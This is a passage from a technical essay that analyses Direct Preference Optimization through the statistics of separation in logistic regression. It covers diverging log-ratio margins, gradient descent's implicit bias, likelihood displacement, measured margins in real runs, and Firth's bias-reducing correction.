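Azar and colleagues use the 80% case to argue that overfitting could be a substantial problem for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and responses that each pair gets few labels. Fisch and colleagues also expect one label per pair, or at most a few. A pair with a single label is always one-sided. If the better response is preferred 80% of the time, that label favours the worse response 20% of the time, and DPO would then drive $h$ towards infinity in favour of the worse response if every pair had a free margin. Three labels all favour the worse response only 0.8% of the time.

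### What the terms of separation mean in DPO

If each response has its own implicit reward, every term from the theory of separation has a counterpart in DPO:

| Statistics | DPO |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | Implicit reward of a response |
| Separating direction | A change in implicit rewards that lowers no winner relative to a response it beat, and raises at least one |
| Unbeaten item | A response that won all its comparisons, so its odds against those it beat go to infinity |
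| Item without a win | A response that lost all its comparisons, so its probability goes to zero |
| Disconnected graph | Responses that no chain of comparisons links |
| Overlap | For each prompt, chains of wins lead from every response to every other |

Preference data often contain two new responses and one label for each prompt. Each prompt's graph is then a single arrow, so the whole data set is completely separated. If the judges disagree about even one pair, separation becomes quasi-complete. The total loss can no longer approach zero, but the margins of all the one-sided pairs still diverge.

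When a prompt has more than two responses, Azar and colleagues expect responses that never win to be much more common than a response that beats all the others. With many possible responses and little data, some responses appear only once or twice, and if they never win, DPO drives their probability to zero. Azar and colleagues would rather keep the policy near the reference for these responses, because there is so little data about them.

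Responses to different prompts are never compared, so the comparison graph of a preference data set is always disconnected. This is harmless because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the policy. But a gap within one prompt is a problem. If judges compare A with B but neither with C, the loss does not depend on the probability of C, so the starting point and the optimizer determine it.

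### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

DPO is supposed to find the same policy as RLHF without the reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues prove that it does if some reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry loss of any reward function equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for that reward, and every policy is optimal for some reward. So if a reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss. The proof works even if the preferences follow no Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues require a minimizer to exclude data for which the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to plus or minus infinity. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves the same equivalence under the same condition.

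One-sided pairs violate this condition. Both losses can then get arbitrarily close to the same lower limit, but no finite reward function and no policy with positive probabilities reaches it. Neither method has an optimal policy to compare with the other's, and each method's result depends on when training stops and how developers regularize it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They argue that the methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. With $r^*$ for the true reward, this requires

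$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the true preference is 80%, the reward gap is 1.39, and at beta = 0.1 the RLHF-optimal policy moves the log-odds by 13.9 towards the preferred response. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 in log-odds, the optimal policy still favours it by 6.1. Yang and colleagues warn that DPO can also reduce its loss while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher, and that the gradient weakens as training proceeds.

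The warning is correct, but in this example the two methods agree. With a free margin and enough labels to estimate the 80% preference accurately, the DPO loss is lowest at $h = 13.9$, so DPO also leaves the rejected response ahead by 6.1. The inequality is better read as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks the responses as people do. Separated data always pass this test if the estimated reward gap replaces the true one, because the estimated gap is infinite and outweighs any reference policy, but they still fail Azar and colleagues' condition.

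Parts of Yang and colleagues' analysis use assumptions closer to the statisticians'. One is that no preference is certain under the best available policy, and another is that comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. They consider the first assumption mild because any smooth model with bounded parameters satisfies it. But bounding the parameters rules out an infinite estimate by assumption. Their own method, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a fixed amount from $u$ for each pair. This only shifts the loss curve sideways, so a one-sided pair still has no finite optimum.

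### Where the analogy is exact and where it is loose

DPO is an exact logistic regression when each pair has a free margin, and also when responses share parameters linearly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) describes each response by a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and studies policies whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. The normalizing constant cancels in the comparison of two responses, so the labels follow a logistic regression with predictors $\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$ and coefficients $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A reward model that is linear in the features leads to the same predictors. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that a policy with a free parameter for every response is the special case in which each response has its own feature.

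Albert and Anderson's theorem applies directly to such policies, but one-sided pairs no longer guarantee separation. Suppose the only feature is length. In one pair the preferred response is 200 words longer than the rejected one, and in another it is 100 words shorter. If $w$ is the coefficient per hundred words, the logit margins are $2w$ and $-w$. No $w$ makes both positive, so the data overlap even though both pairs are one-sided. The total loss is lowest at $w = 0.42$, where the model gives the recorded preferences probabilities of 70% and 40%.

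With more features, such conflicts become rarer. If the predictor lists of all the pairs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, some coefficients give every pair a margin of 1. The data are then completely separated regardless of which responses the judges preferred. Language models have billions of parameters and typically train on far fewer pairs, so separation is plausible for them, but this argument does not prove it because their margins are not linear in the parameters.

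Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, make the problem linear by approximating the network near the reference policy. The predictor for each pair is then $\beta\left(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\right)$, and the offset is zero because training starts from the reference. Assuming the data are separable, they show that the direction of the parameter change converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin among the pairs. A few difficult pairs determine this direction. In experiments with the small language model GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the largest accumulated gradient weights held about 11% of the total weight at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data.

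The linear approximation supports the comparison with logistic regression, but it holds only for small changes in the parameters, and under separation the linear model's parameters grow without limit. A weaker argument applies to the network itself. The loss is positive at every finite margin, so if training can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, no finite setting of the parameters is optimal. Whether a given network can do this on a given data set is an empirical question.

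Shared parameters also affect responses outside the pair. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each token occurs in it. For a single pair of equally long responses, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves probability away from the preferred response and to strings that repeat the token whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

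### Misspecification is a separate problem

A Bradley–Terry model can also fail through misspecification, which means that no set of scores matches the preferences, even with unlimited data. Wills and colleagues measure this with the triangle-curl, which is based on the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A for three responses. In a Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and these differences cancel around the loop, so the triangle-curl is zero exactly when such a model fits.

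Preferences with a consistent ordering can also fail this test. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two percentages imply that 94% should prefer A to C, so the fitted scores are finite but can't match all three percentages.

Separation and misspecification can occur in any combination:

| | A Bradley–Terry model fits, if necessary with infinite scores | No Bradley–Terry model fits |
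|---|---|---|
| **Overlap** | A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| **Separation** | A beats B in all $n$ comparisons | The cycle of A, B and C, each of which also beats D |

More labels eventually end separation if the true preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, but they do not fix misspecification. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the model is misspecified, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

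Pukdee and colleagues also prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if one generator writes the preferred response to each prompt and another independently writes the rejected one. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. The Olmo 3 pairs closely match this setup, with a larger model writing the preferred responses and a smaller one writing the rejected responses. Either model could have written either text, so the true scores are finite. But a specific pair of long texts will almost never occur twice, so the data would still be separable for a policy that can set each pair's margin freely.

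A policy with too few parameters can cause misspecification even when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response the same probability. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely.

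Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. To match them, DPO sets $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$. The fitted model then predicts that the first response beats the second 88% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. With $\beta = 10$, the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, so training makes the policy slightly worse than the reference. Every estimate in this example is finite, and the error remains even with unlimited data.

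## How far do log-ratios grow in real training?

In practice, the log-ratio margin $h$ grows without limit only if the model can separate its preference data and training goes on long enough for that to matter. In theory, separation is likely for large models, but gradient descent widens the margins more and more slowly, so they are still finite when real training runs end.

### How many judgments stand behind each pair

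Most preference data sets contain only one preference label per pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority either use a single rater, as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) do, or publish only an aggregated preference, as Stanford Human Preferences does. Either way, each pair has one response marked as preferred, even if people disagreed about which was better.

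Labellers often disagree. OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the same share $p$ of people preferred the more popular response in every pair, then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$, which gives $p = 84\%$. With one label per pair, about one label in six would favour the less popular response.

Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking a single rater's choice for a unanimous preference. They calculated the policy that perfect training would produce on data with several raters per pair. When all the raters agreed on a pair, the formula gave an infinite probability ratio, so they replaced 100% agreement with a value slightly below it.

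### Can a large model separate the data?

The earlier argument that a linear model can separate any labels required at least as many features as pairs. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows that far fewer features are usually enough. Candès and Sur assume $n$ observations with $p$ normally distributed predictors and labels that follow a logistic model, and let $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio $p/n$. The probability that a finite estimate exists then approaches one if the ratio is below a critical value and zero if it is above.

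If the labels are coin flips, the critical ratio is 1/2, so data with fewer than two observations per predictor are almost surely separated. This case extends an older result by Thomas Cover. Real signal lowers the threshold, because the true coefficients already sort most of the labels correctly and the remaining predictors have fewer exceptions to absorb. Let $\gamma$ be the standard deviation of the true log-odds across observations. For a model without an intercept, which is the case for preference pairs, the critical ratio is

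$$\kappa^*(\gamma) = \min_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(tV - Z,\,0)^2\big]$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $V$ is an independent standard normal predictor that carries all the signal, with its sign flipped whenever the label is negative. The formula gives 1/2 at $\gamma = 0$ and about 0.34 at $\gamma = 2$, where two independent judges would agree about 70% of the time. At that level of agreement, roughly 34,000 features would separate 100,000 pairs.

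The transition from overlap to separation is sharp. Candès and Sur simulated fifty data sets of 4,000 observations for each setting and used a linear program to check each data set for separation. The transition occurred where the formula predicted.

Language models far exceed these ratios. Preference data sets tend to contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and even LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, usually adjusts millions of parameters. But the result does not prove separation for these models. Besides the nonlinearity noted earlier, their predictors are not normally distributed, and many parameters may have nearly the same effect. If the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, complete separation is also impossible for a model of any size.

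Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, count independent directions of variation in the features rather than parameters. If the features are normally distributed, the training data are almost surely separable once there are at least as many of these directions as observations. This is true even when the labels contain a constant amount of noise, which makes it impossible for any model to separate the population the data came from. Separation in a preference data set is therefore not evidence that people agree.

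### Why the margin grows logarithmically

Take the pair whose preferred response won all $n$ comparisons, with a free margin $h$ and beta = 0.1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ raises $h$ by $\eta n\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta h))$. Multiplying by beta gives the change in the logit margin $u$:

$$\Delta u = \frac{c}{1+e^{u}}, \qquad c = \eta\, n\, \beta^2$$

If the steps are small, the number of steps $k$ can stand in for continuous time, so $(1+e^u)\,du = c\,dk$. Integrating from the starting point $u = 0$ gives

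$$u + e^{u} = 1 + ck$$

Once $u$ is large, the exponential dominates, so $u \approx \log(ck)$ and the loss per comparison is about $1/(ck)$.

| Amount of training $ck$ | Logit margin $u$ | Log-ratio margin $h$ | Loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.313 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 20 | 0.127 |
| 152 | 5 | 50 | 0.0067 |
| 22,035 | 10 | 100 | 0.000045 |

Reaching $h = 100$ takes about 8,000 times as much training as reaching $h = 10$. Late in training, doubling the number of steps adds about 0.69 to $u$ and about 6.9 to $h$.

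The margin in a stopped run depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of comparisons only through their product. Halving the learning rate therefore has the same effect as halving the number of steps, and ten passes over one comparison have the same effect as one pass over ten unanimous comparisons. Unlike the infinite estimate, this margin grows with the amount of evidence, but repeated evidence increases it as much as new evidence does.

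Training a network changes the margin indirectly, by updating the parameters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that a small step on one pair changes its $h$ by $\eta g^2$ times the slope of the loss, where $g$ is the length of the gradient of $h$ with respect to the parameters. The formula above then holds with $c = \eta n\beta^2 g^2$ as long as $g$ stays roughly constant. But $g$ often varies more than this, and steps on other pairs also change the margin.

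### Which direction the parameters take

With many pairs and shared parameters, infinitely many directions may separate the data, and gradient descent picks one of them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear model with weights $w$ and a small enough fixed step size,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

after $t$ steps. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one that gives every observation a margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of $w$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. Nothing in the logistic loss asks for a short vector or a large smallest margin. The preference for this direction comes from gradient descent, and machine-learning researchers call it an implicit bias.

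This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An observation with a large margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}$ to the gradient, so as the margins grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the observations with the smallest margins. Suppose two pairs have predictors $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$. The shortest vector that gives both pairs a margin of at least 1 is $(1, 0)$. The first pair's margin then grows like $\log t$ and the second's like $3\log t$, so the first pair alone determines the direction.

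The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues note that the direction can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is tiny, even while the loss on held-out data rises. They also note that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, have a different bias. Sasaki and Sato's result for DPO, described earlier, applies the same theory to a linear approximation of the network.

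The benefit of continued training does not carry over fully from classification to DPO. A classifier uses only the sign of $w\cdot x$, so the length of $w$ can grow to infinity without affecting its decisions. In DPO, the length determines how far the odds between responses move, which changes the text the model generates.

### Early stopping as regularization

Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent stopped at the right moment with gradient descent run to convergence when the training data are separable but the true labels are noisy. Early stopping gives a calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. At convergence, the expected logistic loss on new data is infinite and the calibration error does not vanish. For a broad class of problems, any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many observations to classify new cases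 well, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

They also relate early stopping to an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights. For each stopping time, some penalty strength gives a weight vector within 45 degrees of the early-stopped one, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is loose, but it justifies treating a short training run as a form of shrinkage.

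The guarantees assume the stopping time is chosen using the true coefficients, which nobody knows. By the single-pair formula, the right stopping time depends on how strongly people prefer one response. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the correct logit margin is 1.39, and a pair with one label in that direction reaches it at $ck = 4.4$. If 95% prefer it, the correct margin is 2.94, which the pair reaches at $ck = 20.9$. No single stopping time suits both pairs, and neither of these times suits a pair whose only label favours the less popular response. Developers usually stop after a fixed number of passes over the data or when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling, which at best suits the average pair.

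Azar and colleagues expected a separately trained reward model to cause less trouble than DPO because developers regularize it. Growing margins in a reward model also do not by themselves change the policy's output, so developers can pick the version that best predicts held-out preferences, rescale its rewards and then choose the KL penalty for the policy. The protection comes from these extra controls, not from using two stages. A reward gap of 5 at beta = 0.1 still implies an optimal $h$ of 50, as in DPO.

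The evidence for this difference is indirect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares reinforcement learning against two direct methods, DPO and a variant called WPO. The researchers trained the direct methods on 100,000 samples, fewer than they used for the reward models. To make the comparison fairer, they also trained both methods on the full data set, and both got worse. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause but did not test it.

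### Measured margins

Kruzhilov measured $h$ on about 1,900 held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference data set, after training the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with 14 values of beta. All the runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate for up to six epochs (passes through the data). These are five of the settings, each at the epoch where the model best predicted the held-out preferences:

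| Beta | Mean $h$ | Median $h$ | 95th percentile of $h$ | Beta × median $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 10 | 112 | 0.005 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 87 | 708 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 49 | 321 | 0.49 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 19 | 68 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 3.6 |

Even the largest median logit margin here, 3.6, is modest, corresponding to a predicted preference of 97%. The log-ratio margins look large because they add up over all the tokens of a response. In a pair of 500-token responses, a margin of 708 amounts to 1.4 per token. The margins also have a long tail that the averages don't show. At beta = 0.0025, the top 5% of pairs have margins at least eight times the median.

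These pairs are held out. A model with a free margin for every training pair would leave their log-ratios unchanged, so the growth shows that the model learned something that generalizes. It does not show whether the training pairs were separated. To test that directly, one would check whether $h$ is positive for every training pair.

The table also contradicts the common belief that a smaller beta always lets the policy move further. The slope of the loss in $h$ is $\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta h))$, so a small beta makes every update small. Kruzhilov models training as stopping once this slope falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which gives

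$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

for beta above $2\tau$. Below that value, the slope is too small from the start and the policy barely moves. The predicted margin peaks at about $4.6\,\tau$ and then declines. A value of $\tau$ near 0.0006 reproduces the shape of the measured curve, although the observed means are only about a third of the predicted height. With that adjustment, the fit implies a mean $h$ of about 18 at beta = 0.1. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect because they rescale small gradients.

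The DPO loss is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference. Kruzhilov trained the same model twice on UltraFeedback, another public data set. The first run used beta = 0.01, and the second used beta = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs the held-out losses were almost identical, at 0.521 and 0.522. But the KL divergence from the reference was 0.81 per token in the first run and 0.28 in the second, and the two models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

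Logarithmic growth in $u$ can also mean large changes in the policy when beta is small. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts with beta = 0.01. At that beta, the single-pair formula implies that doubling the amount of training late in a run adds about 69 to $h$. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained model beat its starting point 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This decline is consistent with a loss that keeps increasing the margins, but the win rates alone don't identify the cause.

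### Why trained models still rank many pairs wrongly

Chen and colleagues found that trained models often give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. We wouldn't expect this if DPO drove the preferred response ever further ahead. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the models they tested, including the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, scored below 60% on common preference data sets.

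On the held-out pairs of AlpacaFarm, a data set with several raters per pair, the four models in one comparison had a ranking accuracy of only 40–42%, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. Length matters because each additional token lowers a response's probability, and preferred responses are usually longer. With perfect training, most of these models would have had an accuracy above 90%, though the exact figure depends on beta.

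The result is compatible with growing margins because $h$ measures only the change since training began. Researchers call the share of pairs with $h > 0$ the reward accuracy, and it can be high while ranking accuracy is low. The ranking is correct only if $h$ also makes up for any lead that the rejected response had under the reference policy:

$$h \ge c_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the rejected response's log-probability under the reference policy minus that of the preferred one. Equivalently, as Chen and colleagues prove, the loss on that pair must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c_{\mathrm{ref}})$ or lower. With beta = 0.1 and a free margin, the requirements are:

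| Lead of the rejected response, $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Loss needed to reverse the ranking | Training needed, $ck$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 152 |

The earlier pair, with reference log-probabilities of −40 and −38, needs only $h = 2$. A lead of 50 is much harder to overcome, but it is not unusual for long responses, where small differences per token add up.

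Chen and colleagues also tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF for five epochs. For Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

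This supports the account based on separation. An infinite optimum would eventually reverse every ranking, but log-ratios grow slowly and developers stop training long before then. The reference policy therefore still determines many rankings when training ends, which limits what the theory can predict about a finished model.

The failure isn't universal. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains Ministral-8B on legal preference pairs and scores held-out pairs by the total log-probability of each response, which is the same measure without the length adjustment. DPO raised accuracy from 56.8% to 72.7% on one test set and from 56.4% to 91.7% on the other. Fine-tuning with the same data and training budget, but without contrasting the responses, reached only 60.3% and 58.3%. How many rankings DPO reverses evidently depends on the data and the training settings.

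Higher ranking accuracy is also not always desirable. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for a single epoch, and ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still declining. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

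### Likelihood displacement

As earlier examples showed, $h$ can grow while both responses lose probability. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it happens in many DPO runs. In the run by Pipano and colleagues, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) summed the two responses' log-ratios relative to the reference and found that the total fell steeply during training.

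The loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. Once the difference is large, the gradient is close to zero, so the loss does little to raise the preferred response's probability again.

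Only the preferred response's contribution to $h$ has an upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a preferred response that starts at a log-probability of −40 can contribute at most 40. If $h$ reaches 100, the rejected response must have become less likely by a factor of at least $e^{60}$. A diverging margin therefore always drives the rejected response's probability to zero, but it doesn't limit how far the preferred response's probability can fall. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also makes this point.

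This explains why both probabilities can fall, and Asadi and colleagues offer one reason why they usually do. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the data set. A response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value then contributes a penalty proportional to $t\log t$. This penalty is negative and at its lowest when $t = 1/e$, so the objective favors lowering the probability to about 37% of its reference value. They prove that the optimal policy lowers a response's probability at least that far if some response outside the data has an equal or higher reward. Such a response is likely to exist when the data contain only two responses to a prompt.

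The argument shows that the DPO loss is compatible with a goal that favours displacement. But the loss also follows from the original objective, whose KL penalty covers every response and does not favour displacement, so we cannot tell from the derivation what training will do. Guo and colleagues also review explanations that concern the network itself. For example, when the two responses have similar internal representations, it is hard to lower the probability of one without lowering that of the other.

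Displacement matters when developers choose which version of a model to keep. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer requests. Some versions with a high margin had become less likely to give responses that were already correct. An increase in the probability of the preferred responses was a better sign of a good version than the margin or the accuracy.

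Separation explains why the margin on one-sided pairs has no finite optimum and why the rejected response's probability goes to zero if training never ends, but it doesn't determine whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls. Displacement can also occur when the optimum is finite. If eight of ten judges prefer the first response, the best $h$ at beta = 0.1 is 13.9, and a policy can reach it by lowering the preferred response's log-probability from −40 to −50 and the rejected response's from −38 to −61.9.

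Conversely, a loss can lack a finite optimum and still produce much less displacement. Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO, a variant of DPO that puts more weight on a response's log-ratio as the response becomes less likely. Its loss on a one-sided pair still approaches zero only as the rejected response's probability does. Yet only 4.21% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch continued to fall through the fourth. SquaredPO may simply have changed the model less, since its win rate against the starting model stayed near 51%. Even so, the missing optimum alone cannot explain the displacement under DPO.

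## What does Firth's correction do, and could it be used on preference data?

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed a small change to maximum likelihood that reduces its bias. The change also keeps logistic regression estimates finite under separation, which is a large part of why it became popular.

### Why maximum likelihood overstates effects

In small samples, maximum likelihood estimates of logistic regression coefficients are too far from zero on average (Rainey and McCaskey, 2021, *Estimating logit models with small samples*). This happens because log-odds change faster as the probability moves away from 50%. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another, so the true log-odds are 1.39, and ten judges compare the two. If nine choose the first response, the estimate is $\log 9 = 2.20$, which is 0.81 too high. If seven choose it, the estimate is 0.85, which is only 0.54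 too low, so the two errors don't cancel.

When a fraction $p$ of people prefers the first response and $n$ judges compare the pair, the leading term of the bias is

$$\frac{2p-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 80\%$ this is 0.019 for a hundred judges and 0.19 for ten. With ten judges the formula understates the problem, because all ten choose the first response in 11% of samples. The estimate is infinite in those samples, which makes the average infinite.

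The leading term of the maximum likelihood estimate's bias shrinks like $1/n$. Firth's correction removes this term, and according to Kosmidis the remaining bias is of order $1/n^2$. Older methods estimated the bias and subtracted it, which works only if the original estimate is finite. Firth instead changed the equation that defines the estimate.

### The penalty

In logistic regression, Firth's change amounts to adding a penalty to the log-likelihood $\ell(b)$. His estimate maximizes

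$$\ell(b) + \tfrac12\log\det I(b), \qquad I(b) = \sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the fitted probability for observation $i$. The information matrix $I(b)$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves in each direction. Its determinant is large when the data pin down every combination of coefficients, and zero when some combination has no effect on the fit. Each factor $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ peaks at an even chance and approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1, so the penalty counts against near-certain predictions. Bayesian statisticians know the square root of this determinant as the Jeffreys prior, and Firth's estimate is the peak of the posterior distribution under that prior.

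Now take the pair whose preferred response won all $n$ comparisons, with a free logit margin $u$. The information matrix is the single number $n\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. Apart from a constant, the penalized log-likelihood is

$$n\log\sigma(u) + \tfrac12\log\sigma(u) + \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is the ordinary log-likelihood of $n+\tfrac12$ wins and half a loss. It peaks where the odds are $(n+\tfrac12)/\tfrac12$, which gives

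$$u = \log(2n+1)$$

With beta = 0.1, the log-ratio margin $h$ is ten times that:

| Unanimous comparisons $n$ | Logit margin $u$ | Log-ratio margin $h$ | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 19.5 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 3.04 | 30.4 | 95.5% |
| 100 | 5.30 | 53.0 | 99.5% |

Unlike the infinite estimate, this one depends on the amount of evidence. It is finite but can still be large, since a single label changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000. Beta affects only the conversion from $u$ to $h$, because writing the information in terms of $h$ multiplies it by the constant $\beta^2$.

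The correction also reduces bias, which is what Firth designed it to do. If 80% of people prefer the first response and ten judges compare the pair, his estimate of the log-odds averages 1.375 over all possible samples, close to the true value of 1.386.

Kosmidis and Firth also consider multiples of the log-determinant other than one half. A multiple $a$ adds $a$ wins and $a$ losses to the running example. With a single coefficient, $a = 1/6$ makes the estimate about equally likely to be too high or too low, and some statisticians recommend $a = 0.1$ for better predictions. For a pair with one label, $a = 1/6$ gives $h = 19$ and $a = 0.1$ gives $h = 24$, compared with $h = 11$ for $a = 1/2$.

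### From bias reduction to separation

Firth's main subject was bias, but he also sketched an argument that his estimates stay finite. In 2002 Heinze and Schemper presented the method as "an ideal solution to separation" and demonstrated it on two cancer studies. They conjectured that the estimates are finite for every data set, and Kosmidis and Firth proved this almost two decades later.

The proof shows that the penalized log-likelihood goes to minus infinity along any path on which some coefficient goes to infinity. On such a path, the log-odds of some observations diverge, so their factors $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ go to zero and those observations drop out of the information matrix. The log-odds of the remaining observations stay finite, which is possible only if those observations cannot determine every coefficient. The determinant of the information matrix therefore goes to zero and its logarithm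 to minus infinity. The log-likelihood never exceeds zero, so it cannot offset this, and the maximum lies at finite coefficients. The same argument works for any positive multiple of the penalty, and for probit and Cauchit links.

Firth's correction gives finite estimates as long as the predictors have full rank, meaning that any change to the coefficients changes at least one prediction. For a Bradley–Terry model with one score fixed at zero, this requires the comparisons to link all the items, regardless of which item won each one, which is a weaker requirement than Ford's condition. The correction therefore gives an unbeaten response a finite score, but it provides no information about a response that nobody compared with the others.

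Kosmidis and Firth also proved that the determinant is largest when every fitted probability is one half, so the penalty shrinks the fit towards equal probabilities. An individual coefficient can still move away from zero. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) analysed complications after heart surgery, and the correction raised the estimated odds ratio for patients with an earlier heart operation from 3.39 to 3.56.

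For the basketball data, the correction gives the winless Philadelphia 76ers a finite score and standard error. In Kosmidis's example with 100 perfectly separated observations, it reduces the two coefficients to 5.3 and 11.2 and raises their Wald ratios from 0.003 to 2.6 and 2.8, so the tests detect the relationship.

The usual 95% confidence interval can fail when the true preference is extreme. Ten comparisons allow only eleven possible results, and the largest possible estimate is 3.04, with a standard error of 1.52, so the interval never extends above 6.02. If the true preference is 99.8% or higher, the interval never contains it. Heinze and Schemper often prefer intervals based on the penalized likelihood, but Kosmidis and Firth point out that these also fail for sufficiently extreme coefficients.

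Separation remains a practical concern in medicine. Pin, Bretz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod*, simulated a dose-finding trial with 49 patients and found complete separation in 18% of 10,000 runs, so they adopted Firth's method. The share fell to 3% with 98 patients and to zero with 490.

### Leverage and pseudo-observations

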